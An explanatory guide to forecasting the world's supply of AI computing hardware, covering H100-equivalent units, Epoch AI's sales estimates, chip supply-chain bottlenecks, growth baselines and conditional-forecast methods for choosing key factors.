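# Updating long-range forecasts of AI hardware supply with key factors and conditional reasoning

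## What is being forecast, and how AI hardware is made

AI computing hardware, or "compute", consists of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. A handful of firms design these chips, one Taiwanese manufacturer makes nearly all the advanced ones, and buyers install them by the thousand in data centres. The supply of chips limits how large a system anyone can train and how many people can use it. Governments, investors, power companies and AI researchers therefore want to know how much compute the world will have several years from now. Their forecasts need revising when, for example, a chip factory falls behind schedule or a government changes its export rules.

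### Stock and flow

The compute stock is all the AI computing hardware in existence at a given date, excluding what its owners have retired. The flow is the hardware that the industry adds to the stock over a period, such as a quarter or a year. For cars, the stock would be the number on a country's roads, and the flow would be the number of new ones that dealers sell each year.

A common source for both numbers is *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, over 10 million of them during that year. H100-equivalents (H100e) are a way of counting every kind of chip as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips. Most of the error ranges in the database extend from the central figure by a factor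 of about 1.5 in either direction.

The 20 million figure is cumulative sales rather than the stock, because Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. The difference is small for now, since chips probably last three to six years and more than half of the total was sold in 2025. A forecast for 2031 has to account for retirements, because chips sold in 2025 will by then be six years old, the top of that range.

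### Made, sold, installed, switched on

"In existence" is also vague. A finished chip may sit in its designer's warehouse, then with a server assembler, then in a data centre rack that has no electricity yet. Two forecasters who agree on all the facts can differ by millions of H100e for the same date because one counts chips sold and the other counts chips running.

| State at the end of 2025 | Million H100e | Basis |
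|---|---|---|
| Made | at least 20.7 | Sales plus roughly 700,000 unsold H200 chips in Nvidia's stock |
| Sold | about 20 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Installed | 17 | Invented, for illustration only |
| Switched on | about 16 | Sales three months earlier |

The bottom row is an inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that all the compute sold by the end of September 2025, about 16 million H100e, was running three months later. With a six-month delay, the figure drops to about 12 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that about 69% of the AI compute Google owned at that date was running, and about 74% of Meta's. Epoch AI derived those percentages from an assumed delay of between half a quarter and two quarters, so they aren't independent support for the delay.

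There is little direct evidence on the delay. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and first revenue, and by late that year it reported "within weeks". But chip sellers may book a sale when they ship to a server maker, before the data centre's owner has received anything. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months after delivery. If delays like that kept growing, they would eventually reduce sales, because customers would stop ordering hardware they couldn't run.

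Applying one typical delay to every chip can give the wrong count, even when that typical delay is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the industry had sold 10 million H100e by a year ago and has sold another 10 million since, and that two-thirds of chips are installed a year after sale and the rest immediately. A forecaster who applies the typical one-year delay to every chip will count 10 million H100e running. The true figure is 13.3 million, because a third of the past year's sales are already in use.

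### Choosing a unit

The H100 was the commonest AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which is why Epoch AI uses it as the yardstick. The conversion is

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ 1,979 trillion)

where 1,979 trillion is the H100's own specification. Google's TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion operations, comes out at 0.66. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, manages about 0.26.

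These are theoretical speeds. Epoch AI cautions that chips also differ in memory, how fast data moves in and out of it, and how stable their software is, so one H100e may do more useful work than another. The conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limiting factor.

Counting chips avoids the conversion but treats a weak chip and a strong one as equal. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI.

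Gigawatts are a useful unit for anyone who has to supply the electricity, but two figures can be compared only if they measure the same thing. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by each chip's rated maximum power, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice that. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) gives over 10 GW for 15 million H100e. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the background paper to a scenario about Europe's place in AI, puts world AI data centre capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Overheads and a higher chip count account for most of this threefold difference. Doubling the first figure for overheads gives 20 GW, and scaling up to 20 million H100e gives about 27 GW (a little less if the extra chips are more efficient).

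Dollar figures have a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that the chips of the four largest designers cost about $53 billion to produce in 2025, while Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from its compute business between February and October of that year. Neither figure includes the buildings that house the chips. A dollar also buys more computing each year. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's 2016 flagship but did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

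China's share of world AI compute depends on the unit used to measure it. Using Epoch AI's data on who owns the chips, Europe 2031 puts the share at about 5% in H100e and 11.5% in gigawatts for the same hardware. The shares differ because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Together they imply that a watt in China yields about 40% of the computing it yields elsewhere, since (5/95) ÷ (11.5/88.5) is about 0.4. Europe 2031 still uses gigawatts as its main unit because its readers plan power grids and because Europe and the United States run the same hardware. H100e is a better unit for estimating how large a model Chinese companies could train.

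*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "For someone asking how large a model Chinese companies could train, gigawatts are the wrong unit, and H100e comes closer."*

What the count includes can matter as much as the unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5%, leaving out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. A report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median would raise China's share to a little over 8%.

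### From silicon wafer to grid connection

IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the making of a chip into design, fabrication and packaging. Take one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia designs it and hands the manufacturing to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips. (Google works slightly differently: Broadcom turns its TPU designs into physical layouts and places the orders with TSMC.)

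TSMC builds the processor circuits, known as logic, on a 12-inch silicon wafer that sells for between $16,000 and $20,000. The finest patterns on advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Each finished wafer yields dozens of usable pieces, called dies. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data.

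Advanced packaging joins the logic and the memory on one base. TSMC's version is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, and a failure at this stage can ruin the die and the memory as well as the package.

The chip then goes into a server. Blackwell chips mostly ship in racks of 72. Nvidia sells some of these racks complete, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro also assemble servers. Each chip needs about 1,800 watts of server power, so a rack needs about 130 kilowatts. The most likely buyer is Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Oracle, which together own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Technicians connect the rack to power, cooling and the network. The site draws its electricity through transformers and a grid connection, or from its own generators.

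Epoch AI assumes about 10 weeks between a finished logic wafer and the sale of the chip in its model of chip components, and 16 weeks in a shorter analysis. Adding three months for installation gives five to seven months from wafer to working server. Expanding a stage of the supply chain usually takes much longer than sending a chip through it.

| Stage | Main firms | Time to expand |
|---|---|---|
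| Logic fabrication | TSMC, with machines from ASML | 2–3 years to build a factory, 1–2 more to ramp it up |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Probably years: SK Hynix expects lead times reaching 2028 |
| Packaging | TSMC | About a year for a large increase |
| Server assembly | Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro | Probably months; installing a delivered server takes weeks to three months |
| Data centre | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | Several years for a large new site |
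| Grid connection | Utilities, transformer makers | Roughly 2–4 years for large transformers |

The factory times come from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, who added "No shortcuts," according to SemiWiki. They are consistent with TSMC's schedule for new 3-nanometre factories, which TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* lists as starting volume production in Tainan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the second half, and in Japan in 2028. TSMC can get some output sooner by converting older production tools.

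The memory entry comes from Financial Express' *AI demand could outstrip chip supply for ‘years’, TSMC CEO warns*. It measures how long customers wait, which is only a rough guide to how long a new plant takes. Lead times for data centres vary widely. Europe 2031 gives multi-year lead times for large ones, but xAI's Colossus 2 site near Memphis added a second block of 110,000 chips about six months after its first. The transformer figure is the least trustworthy because it comes from an industry newsletter, Supply Side AI's *The bottleneck is never where the hype says it is*.

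### Key factors, conditional forecasts and binding limits

A key factor is an uncertain condition or event whose outcome would noticeably change the forecast. For someone estimating how long a drive to the airport will take, a possible motorway closure is a key factor. A conditional forecast assumes that a stated condition holds, as in "if the motorway is closed, the drive will take ninety minutes." Whether the motorway will be closed is a separate question with its own probability.

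The binding limit is the input that runs out first, which determines how much hardware the industry adds. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic, so extra logic wafers alone would have produced few extra AI chips.

The limits on AI hardware supply change over time. In June 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quoted TSMC CEO Wei as saying "We are trying not to become the bottleneck." *TSMC CEO says it will be "a long time" before they can* (Thubron) described a supply squeeze that by then had also reached equipment suppliers, power and packaging.

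### Why a trend line needs factors beside it

A trend line is hard to beat for the next few quarters, because the factories exist and customers have placed their orders. Over longer periods, small errors in the growth rate compound. Starting from 20 million H100e, hypothetical growth rates of 2x and 2.5x per year give 40 million and 50 million after one year, but 640 million and about 1.95 billion after five.

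The historical record is too short to determine which rate is right. Epoch AI's sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for several other designers. Nvidia's AI sales jumped in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, so the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. The trend also doesn't account for decisions that companies have yet to make, such as whether TSMC will approve a new factory. If TSMC approves one at the end of 2026, Wei's figures imply that it would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031, so a forecast for 2031 should depend on that decision.

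Trend lines have one advantage over lists of factors because they already include the shortages that the industry worked around. A forecaster at the end of 2023 who treated packaging capacity as fixed would have been badly wrong, since TSMC expanded it nearly fivefold in two years. A useful factor therefore needs a rate of change as well as a current level. Useful factors may also include demand. Thubron points out that the expected years of shortage depend on the spending boom continuing, and if buyers cut their orders, their budgets would be the binding limit, however many factories TSMC had built.

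## Stating the question and building the baseline

A forecasting question works only if two people with the same data would settle it the same way. Metaculus, a website where people post probability forecasts, has one question that comes close to what a compute forecaster would want to ask, *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025). It opened in September 2025 and covers answers from 15 million to 200 million, with an option at each end for values outside that range. In October 2025 it had no forecasts. A companion question, *What will the highest percentage of overall compute capacity* (2025), is about the share the largest owner will hold on the same date. By September 2025 it had drawn 85 forecasters and the forecast stood at 25.4%, but a share doesn't help forecast the total.

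### What the question has to pin down

The title specifies the date but little else. "Capacity" could mean H100e, gigawatts or number of chips. The range appears to be in H100e, but a chip count would also fall within it. The title also leaves open whether to count all chips sold or only those running, whether to subtract retired hardware, and which designers to include. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, Intel's Gaudi and start-ups such as Cerebras, which it thinks together make up less than 10% of the world total. It added Cambricon only after its first release, so the coverage can change while a question is open.

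The source needs a version date as well as a name, because figures for past periods can be revised. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records two large revisions in the database's first three months. In January 2026, new assumptions about Google's chips raised their estimated compute by 36%, or about 0.8 million H100e. In March, a disclosure by Amazon led Epoch to cut its estimate for the Trainium2 chip from 2.5 million units to 1.4 million, a reduction of about 0.7 million H100e. The two changes nearly cancelled out by chance.

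A more precise question would be "How many H100-equivalents will have been sold from the start of 2022 to the end of 2027?" The answer would come from the version of Epoch AI's AI Chip Sales database online on 31 December 2028. H100-equivalents would be calculated from peak 8-bit speed, and the total would include chips from every designer the database covers, without subtracting retired chips. The question also needs a fallback in case Epoch AI stops publishing.

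Waiting a year matches Metaculus' scheduled resolution date, though it looks excessive. Some delay is reasonable because Nvidia's financial quarters end a month later than calendar quarters, and Epoch AI's table from late January 2026 still lacked about two months of Nvidia's 2025 sales.

A question that specifies 8-bit speed measures arithmetic capacity, which may not be what the forecaster cares about. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6x in a year on that measure, while capacity for running AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, had grown 4.6x.

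### Where the sales figures come from

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI works backwards from money. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the researchers start with the AI computing revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter and remove 1–5% for software and cloud services. They split the rest among chip models, mostly using remarks from earnings calls, and then divide by price:

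chips sold = revenue from that model ÷ average price

In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from its Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimates a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, which implies that Nvidia sold between 260,000 and 330,000 of them. Each counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the quarter's Blackwell sales come to between 0.66 and 0.84 million H100e.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided one useful check on Epoch AI's model when he disclosed sales outside China of 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwells through October 2025. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Hopper match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly after a bug fix pushed its Hopper count above Nvidia's figure. Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate is 15% below Huang's figure.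 If Huang's figures are right, the database was missing about 1.2 million H100e of Blackwells, partly offset by 0.3 million too many Hoppers.

Epoch AI has less data on the other chip designers. For Google, it estimates how much of Broadcom's AI chip revenue comes from TPUs, about $12 billion in 2025. It then divides that by an estimated price per chip, based on the cost of parts plus Broadcom's margin, to get the number of TPUs. For Huawei, it combines analysts' estimates, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025.

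The 90% intervals, which are meant to contain the true figure nine times in ten, vary in width accordingly. For Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the January table gives 1.37 million H100e, with an interval of 1.16 to 1.61 million. For Google's newly launched TPUv7, it gives 119,000, with an interval of 56,000 to 183,000. Trainium2 had no interval, and its central estimate turned out to be 1.8 times too high. Errors on individual chips partly cancel in the total, but an error in Nvidia's prices wouldn't, because Nvidia supplies most of the compute.

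### From sales to stock

The accounting is one line:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − retirement rate) + next year's flow

The baseline starts from a stock of 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and a flow of about 13 million sold during 2025. The flow is the 20 million minus the roughly 7 million that Epoch AI's quarterly table lists as sold by the end of 2024. The figure of "over 10 million" for 2025 is only a lower bound, and starting from 10 million instead would lower the 2029 result by almost a quarter.

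Suppose the flow grows 2.5x a year, Epoch AI's latest trend, and chips last five years on average. The obvious retirement rate is then 20% a year, and the equation gives 20 × 0.8 + 32.5 = 48.5 million H100e for 2026.

| Year | Flow (million H100e) | Year-end stock, 20% retired each year | Year-end stock, every chip lasts five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32.5 | 48.5 | 52.5 |
| 2027 | 81 | 120 | 133 |
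| 2028 | 203 | 299 | 335 |
| 2029 | 508 | 747 | 838 |

The two stock columns differ because a flat 20% annual retirement rate removes too many chips from a young stock. It removes about 98 million H100e over the four years, but only about 7 million will be over five years old by the end of 2029. A five-year life means retiring 20% of the stock a year once the stock has stopped growing, but less than 2% a year while sales more than double annually. The actual stock will probably be a little below the right-hand column, since some chips fail early and some owners will replace working chips to free up power or space.

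Even if every chip lasted only three years, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the 2029 stock would be about 790 million, so retirement has little effect on the stock until growth slows. Retirement is different from obsolescence. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, but owners can use such chips for other work for years afterwards.

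Growth in the stock lags growth in the flow because the stock contains several years of past sales. Dividing the equation by this year's stock shows it:

growth multiple of the stock = (1 − retirement rate) + next year's flow ÷ this year's stock

Growth in the stock lags growth in sales. If sales growth jumped from 2.5x to 4x in 2028, the stock would grow only 3.4x that year, and it would still grow by about 60% if sales stayed flat instead. The lag also appears in the data. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, quarterly sales grew 2.9x while cumulative sales grew 3.3x, because the total was still catching up with the surge of 2023.

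### Growth of 3.3x, then 2.5x

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity had grown 3.3x a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x. On 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI put the growth at about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Both figures measure growth in the capacity added each quarter, although the January summary refers to total capacity. If annual additions grow 3.3x a year from 13 million H100 equivalents in 2025, they will reach 1.5 billion in 2029, about 119 times as many. At 2.5x a year, they will reach 508 million, about 39 times as many.

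This apparent slowdown in 2026 comes mostly from a change of starting date. In the January table, sales had already grown only about 2.6x a year from the first quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. Epoch AI had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of quarterly sales, which assumes a constant growth rate. The data covered a year of 6x growth and nearly two years of 2.6x growth, so the fitted rate described neither period.

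The revised rate also falls below the January interval. That interval accounts for error in measuring a constant rate but not for changes in the rate, so it would have been a poor range for a forecast.

The arrival of AMD, Huawei and Amazon in the data in 2024 also raises the slope. They account for about a quarter of sales in the first quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI fitted its line to quarterly sales. Epoch AI expects the effect to be minimal because the three companies made up less than 10% of production at that point, but that figure is their share of the cumulative total. Unfinished quarters lower the slope. The same kind of regression on the January table gives growth of about 3.9x a year up to September 2025, and 3.4x with the part-complete final quarter included.

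Longer records support the lower figure. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, and it found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year over the same period. Neither figure measures world sales, but both include years before the 2023 surge.

It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Juniewicz and You found some evidence of a slowdown, but the evidence wasn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Google's TPU shipments, meanwhile, rose from about 1 million H100e in the second quarter of 2026 to 2 million in the third.

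### More chips and better chips

Growth in the flow equals growth in the number of chips sold times growth in computing per chip. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, the number of chips sold grew 1.2x, from about 2.3 million to 2.7 million, and computing per chip grew 2.4x, from 0.60 to 1.44 H100e. So most of that year's growth came from better chips.

It was an unusual year because Blackwell was replacing Hopper and Google was switching from a chip with a fifth of an H100's performance to one with nine-tenths. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6x a year since 2015. If that continues, the number of chips must grow about 1.56x a year, or sixfold in four years, for the flow to grow 2.5x a year. Growth of 3.3x a year would require eighteen times as many chips after four years. Growth already looks more dependent on chip numbers in the TPU figures for 2026,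 where a 65% rise in chips supplies most of the doubling in compute.

Manufacturing limits affect even the 1.6x. A Blackwell chip contains two pieces of processor silicon in one package, so part of its advantage over the H100 comes from using more silicon. Some past gains also came from lower-precision arithmetic, and Epoch AI thinks most of the easy gains of that kind are gone.

### Choosing the baseline

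The simplest baseline assumes that growth continues at its recent rate. It doesn't require a guess about when growth will slow, and its implied inputs are easy to check. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if past trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. A reader who finds one of these numbers implausible knows which part of the trend to doubt.

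Its weakness is that growth eventually hits a limit. Europe 2031 calculates that if half of all EUV capacity went to AI chips, the machines could produce at most 390–430 GW of AI hardware between 2026 and 2031. If chips keep becoming 40% more energy-efficient each year, growth of 2.5x would pass that limit during 2030.

A slowing baseline avoids this, but the forecaster has to choose how fast growth slows, and there is little evidence to guide that choice. The slowing row in the table below is an invented path in which the flow grows 2.5x, 2.2x, 1.9x and 1.6x in successive years.

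| Baseline | Cumulative sales, end of 2027 (million H100e) | Stock, end of 2029, five-year life |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 3.3x | 204 | 2,200 |
| Constant 2.5x | 134 | 838 |
| Slowing from 2.5x | 124 | 470 |

Assuming constant rather than slowing growth changes the baseline forecast for 2028 by 8%. For 2030, the constant-growth baseline is nearly 80% higher than the slowing-growth one.

The third approach sets the range from past errors, which are measured by extrapolating from an earlier date, using only the data available then, and comparing the result with what happened. Nvidia's record is the longest. In the second half of 2022, its quarterly sales, measured in H100e, were growing at about 17% a year. Extrapolating that rate to the third quarter of 2025 would have given a forecast 20 times too low. Extrapolating 2023's growth from the end of that year would have given one 4 times too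 high. Both methods are cruder than anything a careful forecaster would use, two errors are too few to estimate a distribution, and there are no four-year errors yet. Still, the misses are large and in both directions, and the interval around a fitted trend would not have indicated that either was likely.

A workable compromise is to assume constant growth of 2.5x a year through 2027 and slower growth after that, because the orders and factories for the first two years largely exist, while the later years are constrained by the EUV limit. Varying the annual multiple from 1.8x to 3.3x, a range chosen by judgement rather than estimated, puts the total within a factor of about 1.5 either way at the end of 2027 and about 3 at the end of 2029. Some forecasters skip the trend and build up from supply bottlenecks. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (April 2025) did this for the scenario AI 2027. A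 trend baseline is still useful alongside such a model because it uses different evidence.

On this baseline the Metaculus question has an answer of 134 million, comfortably inside its range, provided that "capacity" means H100e sold. Sales had already passed the bottom of the range by the end of 2025. The 3.3x trend would have ended just above the top. Other readings of the title give other answers for the same world:

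| What "total AI compute capacity" counts on 1 January 2028 | Million |
|---|---|
| H100e sold, tracked designers | 134 |
| The same, with 20% of the stock retired each year | 120 |
| H100e running, three months after sale | 106 |
| H100e sold, all designers | up to 149 |
| Chips sold, of any strength | about 60 |

Counting only the chips that are running lowers the answer by 28 million H100e, nearly three times the difference between constant and slowing growth.

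## Choosing the factors and asking the conditional questions

The baseline puts the compute stock at the end of 2029 within a factor of about three either way. Anyone who follows the industry can name twenty things that might move it within that range, from a shortage of electrical transformers to a war over Taiwan. Each factor included in the forecast needs a probability and at least two conditional forecasts, and each yes-or-no factor doubles the number of combined scenarios. Four such factors make 16 scenarios and eight make 256, so most of the candidates have to be dropped.

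### From a long list to a short one

Forecasters have to restate a factor as an event with a date before anyone can judge whether it came true. For example, "memory" could become "HBM buyers still wait over a year at the end of 2028", with a source to settle it.

The forecaster then asks how much the forecast would change if the event happened. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, a factor that changes the stock by 10% shifts the date when the stock reaches a given size by about a month, which hardly matters in a forecast for 2029.

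A key factor has to be an uncertain event with a large effect. TSMC's new 3-nanometre factories will add a lot of chips, but TSMC has published its schedule for them, and a trend baseline already assumes that sort of growth. A delay of a year or more would be a reason to update the forecast.

A factor is also more useful if its answer arrives early. An answer in 2027 leaves two years to use it, while one in early 2030 arrives with the outcome. Some factors look very informative only because they measure the outcome. Epoch AI works out Nvidia's chip sales from Nvidia's revenue, so learning the company's 2029 revenue would be close to learning the answer. In *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, an essay on helping experts express their reasoning as probabilities, Molly (2025) rules out any factor whose measurement overlaps with that of the main question.

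Overlap between two factors is harder to spot. One way to find it is to assume an outcome for one factor and ask how much the other would still move the forecast. If the second factor would barely move it, using both would count the same effect twice. People can reasonably disagree about overlap because, as Molly points out, two questions that look redundant to one forecaster may both be essential to another who thinks in different categories.

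The table applies these checks to eight common candidate factors for a forecast of the stock at the end of 2029. The events are examples, and the ratings are initial judgements made before any calculation.

| Factor | Event | Effect on the stock | Uncertainty | Answer arrives | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fab capacity | AI chips take over a third of advanced wafers in 2028 | Large | High | Early 2029 | Memory |
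| Packaging | CoWoS output falls short of orders throughout 2028 | Small to medium | Medium | Quarterly | Fabs, memory |
| Memory | HBM buyers still wait over a year at the end of 2028 | Large | High | Late 2028 | Fabs, packaging |
| Power | Chips sold in 2028 typically wait over six months for electricity | Medium | High | During 2029 | Capex |
| Capex | The five largest buyers cut their combined spending in 2027 or 2028 | Large | High | Quarterly | Demand |
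| Export controls | The US lets China buy the best AI chips before 2029 | Small | High | On announcement | Demand |
| Taiwan disruption | Chip exports from Taiwan stop for three months before 2030 | Very large | Low | At once | Fabs, packaging |
| Demand | AI companies' combined revenue falls in 2027 or 2028 | Large | Medium | Quarterly | Capex |

The fab event concerns existing wafer capacity because a factory that TSMC approves now will add little by 2029. AI chips took only a small share of advanced wafers in 2025, so their designers could greatly increase chip output by outbidding phone and computer makers for wafers.

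Packaging capacity is not a key factor in the 2029 forecast, since TSMC can expand it well before then, but it would be one in a forecast for the end of 2027.

The forecast also leaves out export controls, because China's share of world AI compute is small and, while chips are scarce, other buyers will probably take most of the chips that Chinese companies can't buy. But export controls might be the most important factor in a forecast of China's own stock.

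Demand affects hardware supply through budgets, so a forecaster can include it under capex, which companies report every quarter. Power remains a separate factor, although it affects the number of chips sold less than the number in use.

A Taiwan disruption is unlikely but would do enormous damage. Improve the News Foundation's *Metaculus*, a page that collects claims from the forecasting site, reports a 10% chance of a Chinese attack or blockade during 2026. If the same chance held in each of the next three years, the chance of at least one attack or blockade would be 27%. The 10% estimate is second-hand, and an attack or blockade wouldn't necessarily stop chip exports for months.

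The short list is then fabs, memory, power, capex and Taiwan. Merging fabs and memory into one question about chip output would reduce the list to four.

### One factor, worked through

Suppose the question is whether the stock will pass 500 million H100e by the end of 2029. Let E be the capex event in the table, a cut by the five largest buyers. All the numbers in this example are invented. The forecaster gives E a probability of 0.3, and puts the chance of passing the threshold at 0.2 if E happens and 0.6 if it doesn't. The overall chance follows:

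P(pass) = P(E) × P(pass | E) + P(not E) × P(pass | not E)

= 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48

The vertical bar means "given". If news later raises the probability of E to 0.5, the same line gives 0.40.

The value of information is how much the forecaster expects to gain from learning whether E happens. One way to measure it is by the expected reduction in variance. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p × (1 − p), so the variance before learning about E is 0.48 × 0.52, or about 0.250. The variance afterwards is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if E happened and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if it didn't. Weighting these by their probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7, gives an expected variance of 0.216. Learning whether E happens therefore reduces the variance by about 0.034 on average, or 13%.

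There is a shortcut to the amount removed:

variance removed = P(E) × (1 − P(E)) × (difference between the two conditional chances)²

= 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4² = 0.0336

This combines two of the screening checks, uncertainty and size. Size is squared, so halving the difference between the two cases cuts the value to a quarter. An unlikely event can therefore stay on the list if its effect is large enough. An event with a 5% chance that would lower the probability of passing from 0.6 to zero removes 7% of the variance, while one with a 50% chance that would lower it from 0.6 to 0.35 removes 6%.

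Another common measure is mutual information, which uses logarithms instead of squares. On that scale, learning E removes about 10% of the uncertainty. (Anyone reusing the code in Molly's essay should know that it uses base-10 logarithms although its documentation gives the unit as bits. The scores come out about 3.3 times too small, but the ranking of factors is unaffected.)

### When the answers don't fit together

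The total-probability equation links four numbers, and people who estimate all four often find that they don't match. Suppose the forecaster had put the overall chance at 0.55 before thinking about E, but the other three answers imply 0.48. The forecaster could keep 0.55 by raising the chance without E from 0.6 to 0.7, or by lowering the probability of E from 0.3 to about 0.13, but if neither change seems right, 0.55 was wrong.

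Some sets of answers are impossible. If E has a 0.3 chance of happening and the chance of passing given E is 0.2, the overall chance of passing has to lie between 0.06 and 0.76. An overall chance of 0.8 would require a probability of 1.06 if E does not happen. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of forecasts about AI risk, used a survey that checked only the lower limit and prompted people to revise answers below it. That was adequate for a rare outcome, but compute forecasts need both limits.

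Molly takes a more relaxed view of mismatches. In the essay's example, an expert starts with a 10% probability, thinks through what would happen with and without a related event, and ends up at 13%. Molly counts that change as information, and the essay's scoring formula doesn't require the initial and conditional answers to agree. Thinking through cases can improve a forecast, but when choosing factors, the formula can give a positive score to one that makes no difference. This happens if a forecaster starts at 0.55 and then gives 0.48 both with and without E. It's safer to reconcile the numbers before scoring the factor.

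Forecasters can't get an overall median by averaging the medians for each case, weighted by how likely each case is, though this works for probabilities and means. The made-up outcomes below give the same chances of 0.2 and 0.6.

| Case | Five equally likely stocks (million H100e) | Chance above 500 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E happens (0.3) | 100, 200, 300, 400, 800 | 0.2 | 360 | 300 |
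| E doesn't happen (0.7) | 300, 400, 600, 900, 1,300 | 0.6 | 700 | 600 |
| Weighted average of the two rows | | 0.48 | 598 | 510 |
| True overall figure | | 0.48 | 598 | 400 |

Averaging the medians gives 510 million, which is too high, because the chance of exceeding even 500 million is below half. The overall median depends on how outcomes are distributed in both cases, which the two medians alone don't show. A forecaster should therefore ask for probabilities of passing several thresholds, or for whole distributions, and find the overall median at the end. Simulating all the factors together does this automatically.

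### Does choosing questions this way work?

The best evidence comes from a study of a different subject, the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. McCaslin and colleagues, most of them at the Forecasting Research Institute, wanted to find events that would change people's estimates of that risk. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, for about an hour each. They asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would noticeably shift the person's estimate, and turned the suggestions into 75 precisely worded questions.

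Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75, and later about 20 minutes on each one that passed the filter. They estimated the probability of each event and the probability of extinction if that event happened. The researchers used these estimates and the logarithmic measure to calculate what share of the uncertainty about extinction each answer would remove. They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction-market site.

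Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the other kind (p = .025; a gap that large would be unlikely if the two kinds were equally informative). Among questions due to resolve later, they were eleven times as informative on average, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The comparison somewhat favored the interview questions. Nobody had written the popular questions to be informative about extinction, and most of the interview questions had already passed a filter that relied partly on the same eight superforecasters. So the result supports interviewing and filtering together, compared with a weak alternative.

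One superforecaster's answer also had a large influence on the results. The top-rated question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money. The superforecaster gave this a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That answer scored 25%, while the average for the question was 3.55%. Without it, the average would be about 0.5%, and the ninefold advantage would shrink to about sixfold, by a rough calculation from the published averages. The score also depends on the measure used, since the same answer removes only 5% of the variance.

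McCaslin and colleagues had eight raters and found no significant differences between individual questions, so the ranking within their list means little. Opinions weren't very stable either. Two of the seven superforecasters in a follow-up several months later had roughly quadrupled their overall estimate of the risk. The scores measure how much people expect to change their minds. We won't know whether they do, or whether their forecasts improve, until the questions start resolving.

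Even the chosen questions reduced uncertainty only slightly. Those for 2030 removed an average of 1.2% of it, compared with 10% for the invented event E. Compute supply has a few well-understood bottlenecks, so its factors may remove more, but a forecaster who finds that one factor explains half the uncertainty should check whether it measures the outcome itself.

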